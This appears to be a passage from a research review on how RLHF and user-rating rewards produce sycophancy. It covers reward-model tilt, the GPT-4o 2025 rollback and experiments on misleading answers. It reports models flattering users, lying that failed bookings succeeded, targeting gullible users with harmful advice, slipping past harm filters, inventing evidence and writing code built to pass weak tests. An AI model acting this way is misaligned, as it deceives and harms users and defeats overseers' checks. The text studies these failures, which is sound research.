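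The direction can't change in this way when the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, because the ratio of their average weights is then exp(β × tilt) at every β, as in the 60% example. Shapira and colleagues inspected the score distributions for three prompts and found them skewed to different degrees, so the average tilt alone may not predict what hard optimisation will do.

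### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt toward agreement in real reward models using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' published sycophancy tests. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

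The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, but the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was similar for all three reward models and did not fall with model size. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only suggested one.

The researchers then split the prompts into those where agreeing answers had scored higher and those where they had not, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second, as the theory predicts. That model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

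This test supports the step in the argument from reward model to policy. No humans judged the same answers, so it can't show that raters' bias caused the tilt. The instructions used to generate the answers may also have affected their style. The supportive instruction told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which would favour a confident, encouraging tone, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for sentiment or length. Some prompts also contained no false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the assistant's favourite colour.

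Fein and colleagues tested whether a wrong suggestion from the user could make a reward model stop ranking the right answer first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this happened on 55% of the questions that the old DeBERTa-based model had otherwise ranked correctly, 50% for a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, and between 22% and 35% for three newer models from the Skywork series. Better reward models are therefore less affected by a user's wrong suggestion, but the effect remains substantial even in the best of these.

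### A penalty for agreement

If the source of the problem is a gap in reward, developers could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It lowers the score of every agreeing answer to such a prompt by

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or by nothing if this number is negative. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the one this produces is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the 60% example, λ is 0.41 at every β, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and leaves agreement at 10%. The correction blocks an increase, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before.

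Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical in training, so they also propose a single penalty that keeps the average agreement rate constant. With the mixture of prompts in the table above and β = 5, a single penalty of about 0.16 would hold overall agreement at 10%, but the policy would still agree 27% of the time on the prompts where raters favour agreement.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The approach needs a detector of agreement that still works when the policy is optimised against it, and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Users often imply their views without stating them, and a policy could learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses.

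Fein and colleagues edited agreement out of reward models' activations, with inconsistent results. Before the edit, a wrong suggestion overturned 36.5% of one Skywork model's correct rankings on a set of reasoning questions; afterward, it overturned 16.0%. For the Allen Institute's model on school mathematics, the share rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

### Replacing the raters

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on other models, which would not inherit annotators' biases directly. But an AI judge can have its own bias toward agreement, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found in the general-purpose judges they tested.

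Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied how such a bias can enter through a rubric's wording. The Meta researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

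They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for 1,000 steps against each rubric, and against a paired rubric that favoured the opposite of the value. They counted how often the policy endorsed claims it should have challenged. The average was 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasised the values, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000, so optimisation gradually enlarged a bias in the judge. But the effect was modest, and they had chosen the values to make it likely. When they chose 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions.

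Preference data can also cause sycophancy when it isn't about agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the choice of teacher model used to generate the preference data can make a trained policy more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. A policy's sycophancy therefore may not come from human raters.

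### Where raters favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the bias in human choices. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers from two models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. For each example in which the user made a claim, a language model judged whether the claim was valid and rated how strongly each answer endorsed it on a seven-step scale. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

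The final column below gives the winning share of the more agreeable answer when the two differed, calculated from the other columns.

| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

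Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and find that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14 to 15 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and by 4 points in Community Alignment. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. They conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

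It is more reassuring that the preference is local than that it is small. If the 59% applied to false beliefs, a faithful reward model would take a policy from 10% agreement to about 80% at β = 10. But the 59% does not measure sycophancy, because it includes warranted agreement and the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. In Chatbot Arena, the margin on invalid moral claims implies that the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the time when the two differed. That is higher than the 60% in the worked example, and these claims called for pushback.

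Locality protects a policy only if the reward model can tell valid claims from invalid ones. Suppose 80 of every 100 claims are true, and raters prefer agreement on true claims 60% of the time and correction on false claims 60% of the time. Agreement then wins 56% of all comparisons, so a reward model that detects agreement but not truth rewards agreement everywhere. At β = 10, it would raise a policy's agreement with false claims from 10% to 55%, even though raters usually preferred correction on those claims. The sycophancy would then be an error of the reward model alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that data with many valid claims could teach a broad link between agreement and reward, but they did not test how far this happens because they trained no reward model on these datasets.

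### Raters who wrote the question

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a false belief. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the belief. Or the rater may hold the same belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct. The second case should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, which they call author-coupled labelling. They conjecture that RLHF with author-coupled labels produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than RLHF with independent labellers.

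*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use the AI again. The conjecture predicts this, but the experiments don't show that independent raters would have judged differently. In Sharma and colleagues' test, crowdworkers who had not stated the misconceptions still sometimes chose the false answer, so having someone other than the user rate the answers does not remove the bias.

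The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined give mixed support. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, showed by far the largest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. But the largest overall margin was in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only played the user. The datasets also differ in models, topics and instructions, any of which could explain the contrast.

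A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote each prompt and to a stranger, then compare the mixed-pair statistic for the two groups. If prompt writers favoured agreement in 60% of mixed pairs and strangers in 45%, faithful reward models trained on the two sets of labels would push the policy in opposite directions. The result matters most for products that learn from their users' ratings, as ChatGPT did before GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, because almost all of those ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt.

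## User ratings as a reward signal: GPT-4o's 2025 update and simulated users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company explained the mistake in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

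### The added signal

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written guide to model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. The April update changed the use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and the freshness of the data. The changes included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

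Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. In its earlier post, OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

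OpenAI did not explain how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into a reward, but it presumably trained a model to predict them, since users have not rated the new answers the policy generates during training. Such a reward model would learn from ratings of single answers rather than from comparisons, which may matter for sycophancy. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a warm confirmation of a false belief may never have seen a correction, whereas a rater comparing that answer with one that corrects the belief sees both.

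### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed test sets instead of live users, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which compared users given the new version with those who weren't, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, but after two days of monitoring it concluded that the model's behaviour was wrong.

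OpenAI infers the cause and hedges its explanation with phrases such as "early assessment" and "we believe". Neither post gives the reward weights, sycophancy rates before or after the update, or results from a version trained without the thumbs signal.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so flattery that users rate highly would raise both the reward in training and the test results. The expert testers, who applied a different standard, came closest to catching the problem.

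Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned the company. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found a version labelled "HH" too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. According to this account, management approved it anyway because users in the A/B test had returned more often. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI's internal review detected the problem before release.

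User feedback after the launch helped change OpenAI's mind, so at least some users could recognise flattery. Users may have given a thumbs-up to one agreeable answer but found a week of them tiresome or unsettling. The people who objected may also have been different from those who clicked thumbs-up. OpenAI published nothing that would separate these two explanations.

### Restraint and pressure in one reward

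A sum of reward signals can restrain sycophancy or encourage it, depending on the weights. Suppose that the primary signal scores an answer endorsing a false belief 0.2 lower than a correction, and that the user signal scores it 0.4 higher. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the combined reward tilt is

(1 − w) × (−0.2) + w × 0.4 = 0.6w − 0.2

The tilt changes sign at w = 1/3. The table shows how often the policy would endorse the belief after optimisation at β = 5 if it endorsed it 10% of the time beforehand. For comparison, the last column assumes a user signal that favours neither endorsing nor correcting the belief.

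| Weight of the user signal | Endorses, if the user signal favours agreement | Endorses, if the user signal is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 7% |
| 1 | 45% | 10% |

These invented numbers illustrate why OpenAI's account contains two separate explanations. Sycophancy rises in both columns, so a rise after the company added thumbs ratings doesn't prove that the ratings favoured flattery. They could have raised it just by diluting the old signal. In this simple model, however, dilution can raise sycophancy no higher than 10%, the rate before reinforcement learning. It can go higher only if some part of the reward favours agreement.

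OpenAI could learn a good deal by comparing the withdrawn update with the same model before reinforcement learning. It could also retrain the model with one change removed at a time, and have each reward signal score pairs of answers, one endorsing what the user said and one correcting it. To tell whether a learned reward model had exaggerated users' preference between the two kinds of answer, OpenAI would also need to know how often users gave each kind a thumbs-up. People outside OpenAI have none of this data.

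*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives some support to the idea that reward signals restrain a tendency the model already has. It compares models after supervised fine-tuning with later versions and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins. If GPT-4o was already inclined to agree, weakening a restraint would increase sycophancy more than the table suggests. The paper also argues that blaming preferences shifts attention from developers' decisions to users. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's developers decided to reward users' clicks regardless of what those clicks reflected.

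The restraint was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems of its own.

### What OpenAI planned to change

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality issues, even when A/B results looked good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned an optional trial phase for some releases, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. Most of these measures check the finished model. The plan most directly related to the reward was in OpenAI's first post, which said the company was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could help if people come to dislike flattery over time, but it would help less with a user who is wrong and stays satisfied for months.

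### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested what happens when developers train directly on user ratings. They used simulated users, partly because using real people would be costly and ethically difficult. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already had safety training.

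The researchers built four settings. In one, users described a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. In the third, users were considering a risky action, and in the fourth, they had strong political opinions. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated each answer from 1 to 10. After every round, the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad, to stand in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They then updated the policy on these examples and repeated the process with new conversations.

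The simulated-user experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which adjusts the policy directly from answers labelled good or bad, without a separate reward model. The language model playing the user did produce numerical scores, but it stood in for the human rater, and no model was trained to predict its scores.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use when users wanted to hear that. It told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of the trip. A policy can therefore learn to exploit raters without a reward model in between. The researchers didn't test whether adding one would have reduced or worsened the exploitation. The same training also produced harmful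 behaviour in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

### A gullible 2%

At first every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, which Williams and colleagues consider unrealistic for therapy, so they split the therapy users into two groups. The chatbot's notes described one group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the other as able to make their own decisions. Only the gullible group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

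The policy could identify gullible users without being told who they were. In one variation, the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour, red for gullible users and blue for the others, and the policy learned to target the red group even faster. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the policy had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others. These variations had equal numbers of each group, so the policy might not find such weak cues if only 2% of users were gullible.

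The simulation leaves out much of what real users do, and the researchers acknowledge that some of its rules are contrived. Real users may be harder to read and may rate less consistently. The result for the 2% weakens this objection, because it requires only that a small minority of users judge responses poorly and give some sign of it.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting persisted even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. The added data did improve the policy's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those scores overstated how much safer the model had become.

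The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the policy learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

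Standard tests did not reliably detect the damage from training on exploitable ratings. Scores on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, and on a toxicity test, often barely changed. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained policy was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. The developer can still look for harm in conversations like those used in training, but an outside tester does not have them.

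### Why users differ from annotators

An annotator usually judges answers to a stranger's prompt, so the policy has no information about who will rate its answer. As Williams and colleagues point out, the policy can then exploit only weaknesses that are common across annotators. When users rate answers to their own prompts, the prompt carries information about the rater.

Suppose that 2% of people prefer harmful encouragement to good advice 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 10% of the time. If randomly chosen annotators judge every prompt, harmful encouragement wins about 12% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it well below good advice and optimisation removes it. If users instead judge answers to their own prompts, and the reward model can recognise the 2%, it will score harmful encouragement ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than good advice for those users. At β = 5, a policy that initially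 gave harmful encouragement in 1% of its answers would give it to those users more than 99% of the time and to others almost never. The overall rate of harmful encouragement would rise only from 1% to 2%, which an average over all users could easily hide.

Averaging therefore protects against a minority's mistakes only if the reward model can't recognise the minority. The same problem arose in the tax example, where the model could recognise a kind of question rather than a kind of person. The protection can also fail with paid annotators who chat with the model themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

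Memory gives an assistant more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They did not train the models on anyone's ratings for this test, so the models already tended to adapt to the user, and a reward could strengthen that tendency.

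Users also have more at stake in the answer than annotators do, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users favour agreement more because they share the beliefs in their own prompts. There is a hint of this in the comparison datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations and 16.3 in high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the user, the margin was 12.5 points in low-stakes conversations and 2.9 in high-stakes ones. People may want reassurance most when they face a serious decision of their own, while people playing a role may become more careful. The earlier caveats about warranted agreement and differences between the datasets apply here too.

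Still, users know things that annotators don't, such as whether the advice worked or what they meant by the question. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using their comparisons because annotators may be unfamiliar with the growing range of topics. To remove careless ratings, it has users compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model, estimates how attentive each user is from how often they prefer the stronger one, and keeps only the labels from attentive users. That should reduce random error, but it would not exclude a user who reads both answers closely and chooses the one that agrees with him, especially if the stronger model's answers are also more flattering.

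## Persuasive wrong answers: the reading and programming experiments and their re-examination

Most of the experiments described so far lacked either real raters or an independent check on the answers. Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and the over-optimisation curves used a reward model in place of people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured training reward, human approval and correctness for the same policies.

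Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF could make a policy better at convincing people that it is right without making it right more often. Earlier researchers studying misleading answers had usually produced them on purpose, as Sharma and colleagues did when they told a policy to argue for misconceptions. Wen and colleagues gave no such instructions and described their procedure as a standard RLHF pipeline. Critics later disputed that description.

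### Two tasks with known answers

In the first task, the policy answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens on average from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the second task, the policy wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of hard programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

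The starting policies were a Llama 2 model and a DeepSeek coding model, each with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned them to imitate good examples, then optimised them by reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two learned reward models. One was specific to the task and trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The other was a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.

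For programming there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule instead. In a pilot, their evaluators had tested each program on an average of only 2.4 simple inputs. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 to all others. Its verdicts correlated with the human evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators, while true correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49. The rule thus predicted human approval better than true correctness did, but no network had learned it from human ratings.

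After training, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers. They kept 35, dropping those who did badly during practice, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. These evaluators had the passage on screen and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own inputs. Each group judged answers to 250 questions from the starting policy and from the trained one, without knowing which policy had written which answer. Evaluators stated their confidence that an answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

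### More approval, same accuracy

In all three settings, approval rose but correctness barely changed. The table's last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model (reading) | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
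| General reward model (reading) | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy tests (programming) | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers in most of their sample, so each figure in the last column comes from roughly 100 questions. Each increase is therefore uncertain by about 13 points either way, but all three are larger than that.

The reading evaluators did especially badly with the task-specific policy. With two answers to choose from, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Some of those errors were only hesitation, because "not sure" counted as a rejection even when the answer was right. But approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points, while approval overall rose by only 6. If about half the answers were wrong, the evaluators probably approved fewer of the correct answers than before. Training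 had made the arguments a worse guide to which answers were correct, not just more persuasive overall.

Readers used their full three minutes with both policies, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three settings, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

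### How the wrong answers persuaded

Both reading policies made up evidence, but the starting policy's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained policy's was more convincing. When asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy defended the wrong answer with invented economic statistics formatted as quotations, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. The starting policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and readers noticed.

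The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one case the starting policy's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator caught it with the first test. The trained policy's wrong program passed only 26.8%, and the evaluator approved it.

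When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, using the known answers, correctness improved and false approvals rose much less. So the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, had encouraged the misleading answers. On the reading task, evaluators often answered "not sure" about this policy's answers, because it had not been trained to argue well.

Developers who read a sample of answers may not notice the problem, since the same arguments can fool them. A method that looks for deception in a model's internal activations did little better than chance on the policies from these experiments, though it was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

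### What the reward models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the published code as a first step in building on this work. In the reading task with the general reward model, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. However, the trained policies gave the same letter almost every time, answering "A" about 98% of the time in some runs and "B" about as often in others. The published starting policy already chose "B" 88.5% of the time.

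The cause was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question. Its answer was no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. The two reward models received none of the story and scored each argument from only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

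A policy that can answer 12% of questions and guesses between two answers on the rest will be right about 56% of the time. That leaves a little room for improvement, which is perhaps how Wen and colleagues could raise correctness by rewarding it directly. But a reward model without access to the story could not reward correctness, only arguments that sounded right, and a policy without access to the story could produce little besides such arguments.

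Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy gave its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues then withheld the story from the reward model again and shortened it for the policy, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Either the newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove it, and they did not test the two separately.

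This last result is weaker evidence about persuasion than it may seem. Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if reward rose and accuracy fell, but people can also be misled if accuracy stays flat while the arguments improve. A policy stuck near chance could still have been learning to argue better. Testing for this would have required human judges, and the re-examination had none.

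The corrected run has the same gap, because its policy is 72% accurate and nobody checked whether the remaining 28% of answers had become more convincing. If people approved 70% of those wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment, approved wrong answers would make up about 20% of all answers, compared with roughly 22% for the original starting policy and 35% for the original trained one. The gain in accuracy would then have roughly offset the increase in persuasiveness.

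The re-examination also covered only one of the three settings. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and the group had the resources for only one run at a time. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, though it has the same flaw. In programming, they found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not re-run the programming experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of its result.

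### A hurried judge, or a missing input

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's lack of access to the article was part of the design. People with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, they argued, so a reward model without the article imitates a realistic judge. They added that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They had neither instructed the policy to deceive nor rewarded it for doing so, so in their view the deception was still unintended.

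This argument has some merit, since a person reading at an ordinary speed gets through perhaps a fifth of a 5,000-token story in three minutes. But the evaluators had the story and could search it for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The argument also doesn't justify showing the policy only a tenth of the story. In ordinary use, the policy would at least have had a chance to find the correct answer, even though a hurried judge may fail to reward it.

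Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper left these choices out of its account of a standard pipeline. An appendix to the paper does list the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but the paper doesn't mention that the policy's copy was shortened. The experiment is better read as a sign of what RLHF does when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, though a reader of the paper could reasonably have taken it as a sign of what RLHF does by default. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in normal training.

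### Do the tactics carry over to people?

The human judgments still hold after the re-examination. However unrealistic the training was, it produced policies whose wrong answers people approved more often. Tactics that a policy had learned against a reward model without access to the story also worked on readers who had it. This was not inevitable, since the over-optimised summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work scored well with the reward model but put people off.

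Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found a similar carry-over in a cleaner setting in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small "verifier" model to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and a larger "prover" model to write solutions. Half the time the prover had a "helpful" role and earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. The other half it had a "sneaky" role and earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. As training went on, people working under a time limit became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions and better at judging the helpful ones.

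The verifier had learned from known answers, not human ratings, so it could not have picked up its weaknesses from raters. Apparently, solutions that were hard for a small model to check were also hard for people short of time. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well this transferred. Because the sneaky prover was meant to deceive, the experiment shows that such tactics can carry over to people, not that ordinary training will find them. More encouragingly, when the helpful prover's reward depended on both correctness and convincing the verifier, the pressure to convince made its solutions easier for people to check.

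Studies that reward persuasion directly point the same way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adding a reward model to chat models had two small effects. It made them 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 points. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded a model only for how far it shifted a listener's belief. Against stubborn listeners in one set of test cases, the model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Models built on Qwen3, which is newer than Llama 2, also fabricated much more after this training, so the problem is not limited to older models. However, the reward did not discourage falsehood, and the listeners were simulated rather than human.

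### Learned from raters, or built into the inputs?

The wrong answers also persuaded people, but that doesn't show that the reward model got its blind spot from them. The task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts from the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, who could not read the story either. They did have a tool that marked which quotations matched the text word for word. In some sessions two models argued for opposite answers, and in others the judge could question a single model. With the most persuasive models, human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after hearing one side, compared with 60% with no help. The labels that Wen and colleagues reused were therefore probably right more often than not. According to Chandna and colleagues, the reward model had none of the judges' aids.

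A reward model can learn a bias from good raters if it lacks information they used. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and writes a polished argument 20% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. Raters who can check the story approve its answers at the rates below. The scores are the log-odds of approval, ln(p/(1 − p)), that each reward model would learn.

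| Answer | Raters approve | Score from a reward model with the story | Score from a reward model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, polished | 90% | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Correct, plain | 80% | 1.39 | −0.20 |
| Wrong, polished | 30% | −0.85 | 0.41 |
| Wrong, plain | 10% | −2.20 | −0.20 |

These raters are good judges with a slight weakness for polish. The reward model with the story learns that a plain correct answer is much better than a polished wrong one, and optimisation against it at β = 5 makes practically every answer correct. The reward model without the story can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so it averages over them and rewards only polish. Optimisation at the same strength leaves accuracy at 50% and raises the share of polished answers from 20% to 84%. The original raters approve 58% of these new answers, up from 48%, and 27% of the wrong ones, up from 14%.

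The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Wen and colleagues found, and all the labels come from raters who are usually right. The raters and the reward model both wrongly favor polish. This was harmless in the raters because they cared much more about correctness, but the reward model could not detect correctness, so the policy optimized mainly for polish.

Khan and colleagues found a related result without a learned reward model. They had GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, pick the most persuasive of several drafts. When one model argued alone, picking from more drafts made a model judge less accurate, because the side defending the wrong answer gained more from it. When two models argued against each other, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. So a judge that hasn't read the story can avoid rewarding false answers if someone who has read it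 argues against them.

With the general reward model, the missing story is again the likelier explanation. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes normally sees what the voters saw, but in the original experiment it could not read the story. It may well have learned to prefer confident prose from the voters, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that preference from the effect of the missing story. In the corrected run, a reward model of this kind could read the story, and training with it raised accuracy by more than 20 points. Whatever it had learned from users did not stop the policy from becoming more accurate, although the new model and prompts may account for some of the gain.

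The programming experiment is the only one in which a habit of the raters certainly entered the reward, and the researchers put it there by hand. The evaluators tended to check programs on a few simple inputs, the reward did the same, and the policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including ones the evaluators wrote later. Optimisation can evidently find answers that exploit a rater's shortcut when the reward copies it. A network trained on the evaluators' verdicts might have learned the same shortcut, or it might have learned something better from the evaluators who tested more carefully.

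## Repeated rounds of labelling and training

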